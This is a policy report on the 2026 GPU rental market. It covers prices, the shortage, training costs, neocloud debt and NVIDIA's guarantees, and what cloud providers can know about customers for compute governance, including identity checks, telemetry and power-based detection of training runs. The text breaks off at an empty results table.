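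Prices for Blackwell GPUs are harder to establish. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave "implied" prices for 28 November without naming the benchmark or explaining what "implied" meant. The B300 is a newer, faster Blackwell model than the B200.

| Price per GPU-hour | Date in 2026 | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed neocloud rentals, from EconoTimes | 16 October | $2.74 | – | – |
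| Median advertised rate, from EconoTimes | 12–18 October | $3.53 | – | – |
| Implied price, from EconoTimes | 28 November | $2.95 | $9.52 | $10.85 |
| On-demand rate at Nebius | current | $4.50 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| On-demand rate at Amazon, from Spheron | 12 October | $6.88 | – | – |
| Cheapest listing on GPUTable | early September | $0.158 | $3.06 | $3.51 |

The implied series puts the H200 at $6.88, more than twice its H100 price, although Nebius charges only 20% more for the H200. Its Blackwell prices are also above Nebius's on-demand rates. The series may reflect what people pay for GPUs at short notice, when hardly any are free.

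Nebius reports the value of its contracts per megawatt of electrical power rather than per GPU. *AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲*, a Chinese report from August on the results of both companies, cited Morgan Stanley figures. Contracts of three to six months brought in more than $40 million per megawatt a year, while ordinary contracts signed in the second quarter brought in more than $20 million. The benchmark for 2026 had been about $12 million. SemiAnalysis counts roughly 480 GB300 GPUs to a megawatt, so the three figures correspond to about $9.50, $4.75 and $2.85 per GPU-hour. The conversion is rough, since Nebius may measure power differently and also has other GPUs. Still, it suggests that customers in a hurry do pay more than $9 per GPU-hour for Blackwell, and that those who commit for longer may pay half as much.

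### Why prices fell and then rose

SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 prices since 2023. The ranges below leave out the cheapest and dearest quarter of its observations.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
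| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

Prices were high in 2023 because demand for GPUs had jumped faster than NVIDIA and its suppliers could deliver them. Supply then caught up. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the market had cooled. Providers had unrented GPUs and competed on price to rent them out. Most people in the business expected H100 rents to fall further once the more efficient Blackwell GPUs arrived. In December 2025, Introl reported a 64% drop.

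The one-year price had already reached its low of $1.70 in October, and it rose almost 40% by March. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to new demand. Companies began to use AI agents, which work through many steps and so need much more inference than a chatbot that gives a single answer. Use of open-weight models and video generators also grew. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in a quarter, from $9 billion to over $30 billion, and the company needed GPUs to serve its customers.

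Supply tightened at the same time. Contract prices for some kinds of computer memory rose to four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters. AI laboratories also renewed the contracts on their old H100s, which would otherwise have gone to new customers. Some H100s now rent for the same amount as two or three years ago, even though the chip went on sale in 2022.

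Anyone who followed only the composite index would have missed the start of the shortage. The index fell by four cents between October and March, while one-year contract prices rose by 65 cents. It gives hyperscalers the most weight, and advertised rates often change only after contract prices do.

Blackwell prices have climbed faster. Tunguz, a technology investor, used Ornn's index to show that the B200's price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July. Nebius held its first auction of capacity in the second quarter, and Blackwell GPUs sold for 15% more than Nebius had ever charged. Sirois (2026) wrote in *Here's What Nebius' Top Line AI Compute Expansion Means for Prices* that the result exceeded the company's projections. Nebius's on-demand rate for a B200 has risen from $7.15 in June to $8.50.

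There is probably a real shortage, because companies with GPUs to sell have raised their prices and customers have paid. SemiAnalysis's stories of desperate buyers may exaggerate it, since the firm profits from interest in this market and may have chosen the most colourful ones it heard.

### What "on demand" means in a shortage

An on-demand rate applies only if a GPU is available. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April 2026, because existing tenants would not give them up. One of Nebius's price lists showed a B300 at $6.10 an hour, with a note that the only region offering it was closed to new customers.

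A newcomer who wants one GPU, or a server with eight, still has a reasonable chance of finding one to rent. Dozens of providers advertised H100s in October, and the transaction index shows that customers were completing rentals. The customer may have to try several providers, accept an older model or pay more. Once a GPU is free, setting it up takes minutes.

Renting 64 GPUs is harder. When SemiAnalysis looked for eight servers of H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked were completely sold out, and most had none coming off contract. Some of the largest neoclouds had also stopped renting out single servers, so new customers could no longer start with one there and add more later, as was usual.

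A newcomer who wants several hundred GPUs or more mostly has to wait for new construction. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In August, Nebius said it could already sell its planned 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest big contracts, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of its call with investors. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero", although it tracked 323 providers, up from 209 in the previous survey. A company that starts looking for a large Blackwell cluster today should probably plan on getting it in 2027 and making a substantial prepayment.

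A signed contract does not guarantee that a cluster will be ready on time. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported in November that construction delays had affected Nebius in a quarter when its revenue grew 571%.

Customers can shorten the wait by paying more, as the doubled price of Nebius's three- to six-month contracts shows, or by subleasing from a tenant with spare GPUs. The shortage can help tracing, because providers can choose among customers and turn away any that will not answer questions. But it also gives customers who cannot get their own contract more reason to rent from another tenant, which makes tracing harder because the provider may never learn of them.

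### The cost of a training run

A training run at the former US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million.

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 7.0 million | 70.2 million |
| Cost at $2.74, the transacted price | $19 million | $192 million |
| Cost at $3.53, the advertised median | $25 million | $248 million |
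| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| H100s needed to finish in a year | 800 | 8,000 |

Utilisation affects the cost as much as price does. If the developer reaches only 30% utilisation, the larger run takes 94 million GPU-hours and costs $257 million at the transacted price. The totals exclude storage, failures, staff and the experiments before the final run.

Newer GPUs cost more per hour but finish sooner. A B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU server performs roughly 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so the larger run would take 31 million GPU-hours on B200s. At Nebius's on-demand rates, it would cost about $262 million, compared with $316 million on H100s. The saving disappears if the developer can rent H100s at $2.74 an hour but has to pay the full on-demand rate for B200s.

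No one could rent 32,500 H100s for 90 days at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The order is far too large for the on-demand market, and 90 days is far too short for a provider that wants a five-year contract. A developer that needs this many GPUs would normally sign a contract for several years and use the cluster for one model after another. Such a contract is hard to hide, at least from the provider.

A well-funded start-up could, however, afford the $19 million for the smaller run. Renting 800 GPUs for a year is an ordinary reserved contract, and a company could cross the EU's threshold with one like that.

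### Renting against owning

Whether it is cheaper to buy depends on how long the GPU stays useful and how many hours it works. Spheron gives $25,000 to $35,000 as the price of an H100 in July 2026, without the server. Suppose the buyer pays $45,000 per GPU including its share of the server and network, and another $0.50 an hour for power, space and maintenance, whether the GPU is busy or not. The alternative is to rent on demand and pay only for the hours it needs. Owning is then cheaper when

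share of hours in use > (purchase price ÷ hours in the GPU's life + hourly running cost) ÷ hourly rent

The table gives the share at which the two cost the same.

| Useful life | Rent at $1.70 | Rent at $2.74 | Rent at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Renting always cheaper | Renting always cheaper | 87% |
| 3 years | Renting always cheaper | 81% | 63% |
| 4 years | Renting always cheaper | 65% | 51% |
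| 5 years | 90% | 56% | 43% |

When renting cost $1.70 an hour, the one-year contract price in October 2025, buying hardly ever made sense. At $2.74, buying is cheaper than renting for a company that can keep its GPUs busy two-thirds of the time for four years. Introl's similar rule of thumb is to rent below 50% use and consider buying above 70%. Interest at 10% a year would add about $0.26 an hour to the cost of owning, which would raise the thresholds in the middle column by about nine percentage points. Any resale value would lower them.

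The chip's useful life is the hardest part to guess. Some tenants have renewed H100 contracts until 2028, so they expect the chip to be worth having for about two more years. Someone who buys an H100 now and gets only those two years from it would pay more than if they had rented at $2.74. Buying could compare better for a new Blackwell GPU, but purchase and rental prices are changing too quickly to be sure.

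The comparison also changes for a tenant with a reserved contract, who pays for idle hours as an owner does. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, owning becomes cheaper once the GPU has lasted 2.3 years, regardless of how much it is used. For the 10^26 FLOP run, 32,500 GPUs would cost nearly $1.5 billion to buy, almost eight times the rent for 90 days, so buying makes sense only for a developer with years of further work for them.

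Buying chips doesn't get around the shortage either. *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Morgan, 2026) indicated in July that NVIDIA's and AMD's output for the rest of the year was already committed. A buyer also needs a data centre with enough power. Meanwhile, large tenants are taking on some of the owner's costs. Customers' prepayments covered 50% to 60% of the capital spending related to Nebius's four biggest second-quarter contracts, which were worth more than $1 billion each on average. Nebius will still own the equipment when those contracts end.

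## Who the providers are and who finances them

Hundreds of companies now rent out GPUs, but most are small. The larger ones depend on a few customers and buy chips with money borrowed against those customers' contracts. NVIDIA sells to these companies, invests in some of them, guarantees some of their obligations and rents GPUs back from a few. The financing matters for oversight because whoever finances a cluster can ask who will use it.

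### Many providers, most of them small

The number of GPU clouds SemiAnalysis tracks has more than doubled since it began counting in October 2024. The earlier figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) and the latest from Nanos and colleagues.

| Published | Providers tracked | Providers rated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 124 | – |
| March 2025 | 169 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 209 | 84 |
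| September 2026 | 323 | 77 |

The counts are approximate. Blocks and Files reported 131 companies on the first ClusterMAX list, but SemiAnalysis now gives 169 for the same list. Some of the apparent growth may be due to SemiAnalysis getting better at finding small providers, but much of it is probably real, because a shortage is a good time to start a GPU cloud.

The 2025 list had separate categories for traditional hyperscalers, "neocloud giants", newer neoclouds, and sovereign neoclouds, which serve customers who want computing power under their own country's control. It also included brokers, aggregators, suppliers of management software, and clusters that venture-capital firms keep for the start-ups they fund. If the 2026 count includes all of these, fewer than 323 companies operate their own GPUs.

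Most of the providers have very little capacity. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) estimated in November 2025 that the 84 providers it rated covered 95% of the market by volume. The other 125 therefore shared about 5%, an average of 0.04% each. Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated, and Epoch AI attributes 71% to five US hyperscalers.

A government could cover about 95% of rented computing power by regulating fewer than a hundred companies. The remaining 5% would still be enough for some large projects. OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 5% of the market was probably more than 87,000. A year-long training run at the EU's threshold needs only about 800. A customer might have to rent from several small providers to get that many for the same period, and chips in different places would be hard to use together.

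### How SemiAnalysis grades providers

For ClusterMAX 3.0, Nanos and colleagues reviewed 77 providers. SemiAnalysis tests clusters, interviews customers and reads providers' technical documents, security certificates and service guarantees. It has interviewed more than 200 users since it began. Its ten criteria include security, reliability, networking, storage, price and availability.

SemiAnalysis gave medals to 19 providers. CoreWeave and Nebius are in the top tier, Platinum. Google and Oracle have Gold. Microsoft's Azure, Lambda, Firmus, GMI and TensorWave have Silver, and Crusoe is among those with Bronze. Another 15 received a "Participation Ribbon", which SemiAnalysis gives to providers it thinks do the bare minimum. It reviewed 43 others but gave them neither a medal nor a ribbon.

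ClusterMAX grades are relative, and SemiAnalysis raised its standards in 2026, so a provider could lose a medal without getting worse. Crusoe dropped to Bronze even though it has NVIDIA's Exemplar status. It can have both because Exemplar status measures training speed, while ClusterMAX assesses the whole service. ClusterMAX also covers only managed clusters, so a company that rents bare metal to AI laboratories could be one of the world's largest providers and have no medal.

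SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market beyond the deals it brokers. It sells institutions a cost model for AI clouds and a series of rental prices, and has used both in its ClusterMAX reports. It also sells consulting, including technical checks of the kind investors commission before investing in a company. Price also plays an odd part in its grades. SemiAnalysis describes Platinum providers as able to charge more than their rivals, and it mentioned Nebius's high prices when it promoted the company to a higher grade. A high price may show that customers value the service, but in a shortage it may show only that they had no alternative.

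### A few very large tenants

At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for 85% of the revenue that CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, expected from contracts it had already signed. By November, no customer accounted for more than 35%, according to Alpha Spread's summary of the company's call with investors.

That is an improvement, but the backlog was still concentrated. CoreWeave put it at just over $55 billion in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *CoreWeave*, list three agreements with OpenAI worth $22.4 billion in total and a six-year agreement with Meta worth $14.2 billion. Together these equal about two-thirds of the backlog. The OpenAI agreements alone would be 40%, but CoreWeave reported 35%, so it had presumably already earned some of that revenue or did not yet count all of it.

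The backlog has since more than doubled. It reached $104 billion in June 2026, and CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as "sold out", as Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*. By the end of September it was $132.5 billion.

Other neoclouds also depend on very large contracts, some far bigger than Nebius's billion-dollar deals. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy $45 billion of computing power from Nscale, equal to about a third of CoreWeave's backlog. The two companies were reportedly discussing another deal of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. If they sign it, Anthropic's commitments to Nscale will total $90 billion.

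The same few AI laboratories also matter to NVIDIA, although they mostly rent its chips from others. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, estimates that the major laboratories will contribute about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). In August she expected their demand to make up about a quarter of NVIDIA's business the following year.

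### How a contract becomes a loan

A neocloud may sign up a tenant before it has the money to buy the GPUs. In November 2026 ChronoScale and another company, STN, agreed to run a campus in Odessa, Texas, for an AI laboratory they did not name. The deal covers 65 megawatts and is worth up to $7.5 billion over six years (Sean, 2026, *ChronoScale's $7.5B Odessa deal*). That comes to about $19 million per megawatt a year, close to the rate on Nebius's ordinary new contracts. ChronoScale had secured the electricity but had not yet completed the loan for the GPUs, and it has to cover the funding gap itself until it does.

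Terms differ, but a loan of this kind usually works as follows:

1. The tenant commits to pay for a fixed amount of capacity for several years, whether or not it uses all of it.
2. The neocloud sets up a subsidiary to buy the GPUs and collect the rent.
3. Lenders advance most of the purchase price, often in stages as the equipment arrives. In return they get a claim on the GPUs and on the rent.
4. Once the tenant has accepted the cluster, its rent covers power and upkeep first, then interest and repayments. The neocloud keeps the rest.
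5. If the subsidiary stops paying, the lenders can take over the GPUs and the contract. With a recourse loan, they can also claim money from the parent company. With a non-recourse loan, they generally cannot.

CoreWeave has both recourse and non-recourse debt. The tenant's contract is often more important security than the GPUs, which lose value quickly and are of little use to a lender that seizes thousands of them unless it can find someone to use them. So a lender has good reason to check who the tenant is. The public does not know which laboratory will use the Odessa campus, but a bank would be unlikely to lend billions of dollars against the laboratory's promise to pay without finding out. However, the lender is checking the company that pays. If a hyperscaler signs the contract and resells the capacity, the lender can be satisfied without knowing much about the final user.

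### What happens if rents fall or a tenant leaves

Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 H100s for $450 million, including servers and network. It borrows three-quarters of the money at 10% interest and repays the loan in four equal annual payments of about $106 million. Power, space and maintenance cost $0.50 per GPU-hour, or $44 million a year.

| Situation | Rent received in a year | Left after running costs | Left after loan payments |
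|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant pays $2.74 an hour for every GPU | $240 million | $196 million | $90 million |
| The tenant leaves and others rent every GPU at $1.70 | $149 million | $105 million | −$1 million |
| The tenant leaves and others rent half the GPUs at $2.74 | $120 million | $76 million | −$30 million |

The neocloud needs about $1.72 an hour per GPU to meet its payments if every GPU is in use. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour per GPU in October 2025, so prices have been low enough to leave the borrower short within the term of a loan like this.

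A fall in market rents does not harm the neocloud while the original tenant keeps paying the agreed price. The neocloud is in danger if the tenant leaves when rents are low. These are likely to happen at the same time, because if demand for AI weakens, laboratories earn less and may be unable to honour their contracts, while other customers also want fewer GPUs. A prepayment partly protects the neocloud, but it reduces the rent the tenant owes later, when the loan repayments are due.

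Rents are high in late 2026, so a neocloud might even gain if an old tenant left. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $9 million a year per megawatt of power in use, while Nebius was signing ordinary contracts at more than twice that. The comparison is rough because newer GPUs cost more to buy and the companies may measure power differently, but many of CoreWeave's existing tenants are probably paying less than a new one would.

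The newsletter article *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* (Sean, 2026) reports CoreWeave's third-quarter results, which show how much debt this business can involve.

| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Net interest expense | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Capital spending | $14.5 billion |
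| Total debt at the end of the quarter | $46.9 billion |
| Customer prepayments and deposits due within three months | about $9 billion |

CoreWeave's interest expense was four times its operating income. Operating income is what remains after subtracting depreciation, the gradual loss in value of equipment the company has already bought. Depreciation uses no cash, so CoreWeave may still have enough coming in to pay its interest. It expects to pay between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter. Capital spending was four times revenue, so the company relies on new borrowing and customers' prepayments to keep building.

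Construction delays may be a more immediate problem than falling rental prices for chips. CoreWeave has contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but had only about 1.7 gigawatts in use at the end of September. It added roughly 200 megawatts that quarter. At that rate the rest would take more than three and a half years, although CoreWeave expects to speed up. A provider can owe interest and data-centre rent before its customers start paying. CoreWeave's operating lease liabilities, mostly for data centres, more than doubled in nine months to $18.7 billion.

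The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 led investors to examine these debts more closely. Technology shares had their worst day in a year on 5 November, and Reuters reported that concern about financing was one reason. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worry that neoclouds have taken on too much debt, and discusses how many the market and NVIDIA can support. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a neocloud to raise its own part of a cluster's funding, and lenders may then offer less or charge more.

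It is unclear how much the sell-off has reduced lending. On 10 November CoreWeave raised the lower end of its spending forecast for the year to $37 billion because it expected to deliver clusters sooner. Nine days later ChronoScale still did not have its GPU loan, but it had only just signed its contract, so the sell-off may not be the reason.

### NVIDIA's part in the financing

NVIDIA is mainly a supplier. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It also gives customers credit by letting them pay later. Tunguz (2026) calculated from the previous quarter's accounts that NVIDIA's average wait for payment had lengthened from 45 to 60 days. Customers owed it $63 billion.

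NVIDIA also invests in some of its customers. In August, Tunguz estimated that NVIDIA held shares worth $101 billion in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. The total includes AI developers, so its holdings in neoclouds, which rent out GPUs, are worth less than that.

As a guarantor, NVIDIA promises to pay only if a partner defaults and other conditions apply. Its guarantees had a maximum value of $118 billion in October, up from $108.5 billion three months earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). NVIDIA had paid nothing under them by 25 October.

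Up to $105 billion of that concerns one project, the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, where the developer SB Energy is to provide 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI. Dina (2026) explained in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that the guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. Under such a guarantee, the guarantor typically pays the difference if a building turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. This protects the building's financiers if its value falls, but does not make NVIDIA responsible for every payment OpenAI misses.

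The guarantees for everyone else are growing faster. In July they totalled $3.5 billion and covered the land, power and building shells of selected AI cloud partners. If the limit for Ohio has stayed at $105 billion, these other guarantees had reached about $13 billion by late October. EconoTimes had also reported that NVIDIA was considering billions of dollars of credit support for Nscale's data centre for Anthropic.

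Finally, NVIDIA is itself a customer, and by November 2025 it had committed $26.0 billion to its own cloud rentals. It has also offered neoclouds a deal that guarantees them a minimum payment, according to Fortune (2026). The guarantee makes it easier for a neocloud to borrow. In the example of the 10,000 H100s, a promise from NVIDIA to pay $1.72 an hour for any GPU that nobody else rented would cover the whole loan.

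### Is the financing circular?

Critics say that NVIDIA is paying for its own sales. It buys shares in a neocloud, which uses the money to buy GPUs from NVIDIA. NVIDIA then reports the purchase as revenue, which makes both companies look more successful. If the neocloud has few customers apart from NVIDIA and the laboratories that NVIDIA also supports, the sales are weak evidence of independent demand.

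Tunguz argues that NVIDIA was funding the buyers who made up for slower growth among the hyperscalers. He cites its second-quarter sales, which grew by 13% from the previous quarter for hyperscalers and by 25% for everyone else. He also adds up NVIDIA's supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings, which total $581 billion. That total overstates its support for customers, because about $279 billion of it is orders NVIDIA has placed with its own suppliers.

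NVIDIA's shareholdings were worth roughly as much as one quarter's revenue, but borrowing multiplies their effect on its sales. A neocloud that pays for 25% of a cluster with its own money and borrows the rest can turn $1 billion from NVIDIA into $4 billion of equipment, most of which NVIDIA may sell. The shareholdings' $101 billion value includes gains on old investments, so NVIDIA has not necessarily given its customers that much cash.

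Later sales data weaken the criticism somewhat. In August, Kress said that customers other than hyperscalers made up about half of NVIDIA's data-centre business (Estrada, 2026). The comparable share seems to have been 44% in the next quarter, so the hyperscalers, which can buy GPUs without NVIDIA's help, accounted for most of the latest growth. NVIDIA would still lose a lot of business if the AI clouds stopped buying.

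Another complaint is that NVIDIA can decide which companies succeed. GPUs are scarce, and a provider with NVIDIA's guarantee can borrow more cheaply than a rival without one. NVIDIA may also expect something in return. OpenAI promised to use only NVIDIA equipment at the Ohio campus in exchange for the guarantee, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). When a dominant supplier pays for exclusivity, competition lawyers usually ask whether rivals can still reach customers. Here, AMD and other chip designers have lost the chance to supply a very large project, though they can still sell to OpenAI elsewhere.

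Kress defended the investments in August, saying that they would bring excellent returns and that "our risk is limited". She argued that other customers could use the equipment if a partner changed its plans. This is reasonable when one company fails and GPUs are scarce, but much less reassuring if demand falls everywhere, because nobody may want the equipment. NVIDIA would then have to pay out on guarantees just as its shareholdings lost value and its chip sales declined, and it would still owe its suppliers for the parts it had ordered. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer.

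NVIDIA has since become more cautious, at least in what it tells investors. Jensen Huang, who had led the investment drive, resigned as chief executive on 11 November, and the board appointed Kress as his interim successor, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2026). Technopolis News cites reports that Kress had earlier cut the OpenAI guarantee from a proposed $250 billion. In November she said that the guarantee would apply only once the project's financing, land, power and chip orders were under way, which she called a clarification of existing terms. She also said that NVIDIA was looking carefully at which types of company to finance. It is too early to know whether NVIDIA will turn many companies away. The lack of payments so far is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe, since most of them take effect gradually as builders complete the projects.

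A neocloud that needs NVIDIA's guarantee to get a loan has little power to refuse NVIDIA's conditions. This gives NVIDIA another way to require customer checks, besides refusing to rent from providers that don't do them. The requirement would apply only to providers that need NVIDIA's help, and NVIDIA would have to accept that enforcing it might reduce sales.

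## What a provider can know about its customers and their work

When NVIDIA, a lender or a government asks a provider to check its customers, the provider has only its own records. It needs to establish who signed the contract, who uses the GPUs, what they run, and how much computing power they use in total. Providers usually have good records of who signed and how many GPU-hours they supplied. They know much less about the final user, and usually nothing about what the customer rents elsewhere.

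| What the provider wants to know | Useful records | Who holds them | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Company papers, identity documents, payments | The provider and its bank | At the company that signs and pays, unless someone investigates its owners |
| Who the final user is | Logins, network addresses, the tenant's own customer list | Partly the provider, mostly the tenant or reseller | At the tenant's accounts |
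| What is running | Metering, readings from the GPUs, power draw, network traffic | The provider, with fewer on bare metal | At the kind of work; they rarely show its purpose |
| How much the user runs in total | GPU-hours | Each provider separately | At the provider's own data centres |

### Who signed the contract

Providers already collect most of what they need to identify a customer. From interviews with providers and their privacy policies, Heim and colleagues found that providers typically hold names, identity documents, tax numbers, and bank and card details. They also hold the network address, time zone, device and language used for each login. Customers can falsify many of these details. A payment from a company's bank account is stronger evidence of identity than a billing address, because the bank has normally checked who the company is.

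A company formed last month can have a genuine registration, director and bank account and still belong to someone the provider would have turned away. The provider therefore has to look for the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls the company. Banks investigate their riskiest customers this way, sometimes by commissioning a report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers do the same for customers who rent enough GPUs to train a leading model. There are few such customers, and a report would cost little compared with a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. The expense would not be justified for a customer who rents one GPU for an afternoon.

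A customer's owner can also change after the check. The customer could be acquired during a three-year contract, and the provider may not find out unless the contract requires the customer to report it.

### Tenant and final user

Even a thorough check of the tenant may not identify the final user. The tenants in NVIDIA's guide for GB300 clusters, for instance, are inference companies with customers of their own. If a developer hires one to serve a model to a million people, the provider sees traffic arrive and GPUs become busy, but its only contract is with the inference company. The guide recommends that the provider supply the gateway where requests enter, which can decrypt them and check their access keys. But a key may identify only an account with the inference company, whose records link the account to a customer.

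Subsidiaries cause a similar problem. A parent company can set up a subsidiary to sign the contract while the parent's engineers do the work. The provider may find some clues in its logs. NVIDIA says that the security logs partners export should identify the account, time, action and, where applicable, source network address. Partners must also be able to supply logs of all traffic entering and leaving the tenant's private network. If a tenant has its registered office in one country and every login comes from another, the provider can ask why. There may be an innocent reason, since companies have foreign offices and engineers travel. Users can also disguise their addresses, so logins that appear to come from the expected country are weak evidence of where the users are.

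A provider that sells through a reseller may not see the individual customers. It sends one invoice to the reseller, which signs its own contracts with the companies that use the GPUs and collects their payments. The reseller has a commercial reason to keep their names private, because the provider could offer them a lower price directly. Someone could still trace the final user from one company to the next, but only if each company kept records and either agreed or was legally required to share them.

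Privacy duties also limit what the provider can look at. Heim and colleagues report that providers open customers' data only with permission, when they need to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. The law generally protects information about companies less than information about people. The EU's data protection law, for example, does not normally prevent a provider from recording that a company rented 5,000 GPUs. But login records contain engineers' names, and requests to a model can contain almost anything about the people who send them. Sending personal data abroad is harder still, because the European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring it from the EU to the United States. A provider that reports European users to a US agency could therefore face conflicting legal duties.

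Some records also disappear quickly. If an investigator arrives two months after a rental ends, a provider that kept its security logs for only the 30 days NVIDIA requires may have the contract and invoices but no record of who logged in.

### What the provider sees at each level of service

A provider sees more of a customer's work when it runs more of the software. The table shows what it can usually see without opening the customer's files. Exactly what it can see depends on the contract and the equipment.

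| Level of service | What the provider can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model access by the request | The model, the number and length of requests, and technically their content | What the customer does with the answers |
| Managed cluster | Each job's size and duration, how busy its GPUs are, and its use of storage and the network | The purpose of the job, and the code and data unless it has permission to look |
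| Virtual machine | The machine's size, hours, power and traffic, and sometimes how busy its GPUs are | The programs inside the machine |
| Bare metal | The number of servers, their hours, power and traffic | Almost everything in the operating system and above |

NVIDIA requires partners to let bare-metal tenants supply their own operating system. Installing it removes any monitoring program the provider had put on the server. The provider still controls the network, the power supply and the management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server and report faults. NVIDIA expects the provider to keep each server's console output, mainly messages from the operating system, for at least a day. These messages might show that a GPU had failed, but they would seldom show which model the tenant was training.

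Shared storage can be more informative. NVIDIA wants partners to measure storage traffic for each volume, client machine and, where possible, job. A training job regularly saves checkpoints, so a tenant that writes a terabyte every hour at the same minute is probably training a large model. NVIDIA asks for this detail to find faults in clusters it rents. A provider could use the same measurements to check what its other tenants say about their work.

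AI laboratories usually rent bare metal for their largest jobs, so the provider knows least about the software on the clusters that matter most to governments. Heim and colleagues propose starting with the hardware ordered, because a customer that wants tens of thousands of GPUs on one fast network is much more likely to be training a large model than a customer that wants 50. They suggest that the provider ask customers placing such large orders to declare what they will run, then compare the declarations with measurements.

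The size of a computing job is a less helpful clue when the suspect is a whole country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could check each other's compliance, points out that a government controlling all the chips could split one large job into many that look harmless.

### What encryption hides

NVIDIA requires partners to encrypt traffic between servers and traffic entering or leaving the cluster. Anyone who holds the keys can read this traffic, but a tenant can add its own encryption, which the provider cannot remove. The provider can still see how much data moves, when, and between which machines.

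*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers devices called network taps, which would copy samples of the data going into and out of AI chips. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a small random sample. Taps on the links between GPUs inside a server would be very difficult to install, while taps further out would miss much of the data that the GPUs exchange. If the tenant encrypts the data, the sample shows little more than an ordinary traffic log.

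Confidential computing goes further by protecting data while the chip is working on it. The processor keeps the tenant's code and data in a protected area that it doesn't let the provider read, even though the provider owns the machine. NVIDIA's H100 and recent server processors from Intel and AMD support this. A provider that receives a court order could then hand over its logs and the encrypted files, but not the model.

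Confidential computing could also help a tenant prove something about its work. The chip can produce a signed statement about the software it is running, so a developer might be able to show that it ran a particular safety test without revealing the model's weights. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated such methods in commercial use. Even with confidential computing, the provider can still see how many GPUs a tenant uses, for how long, and how much power they draw. Researchers have been testing how much they can infer from this information.

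### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use power differently. Each step of inference passes data forward through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. The update depends mainly on memory speed, so the GPU's power draw dips briefly. In a large cluster, the GPUs also pause together to exchange results, so the whole installation's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

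Four studies used these differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read the GPU's built-in counters for measures such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables so they did not have to trust readings from its software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but looked for any departure from the work the operator had declared. A meter for a whole building would be easier to install, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what one could detect.

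| Study | Test | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|
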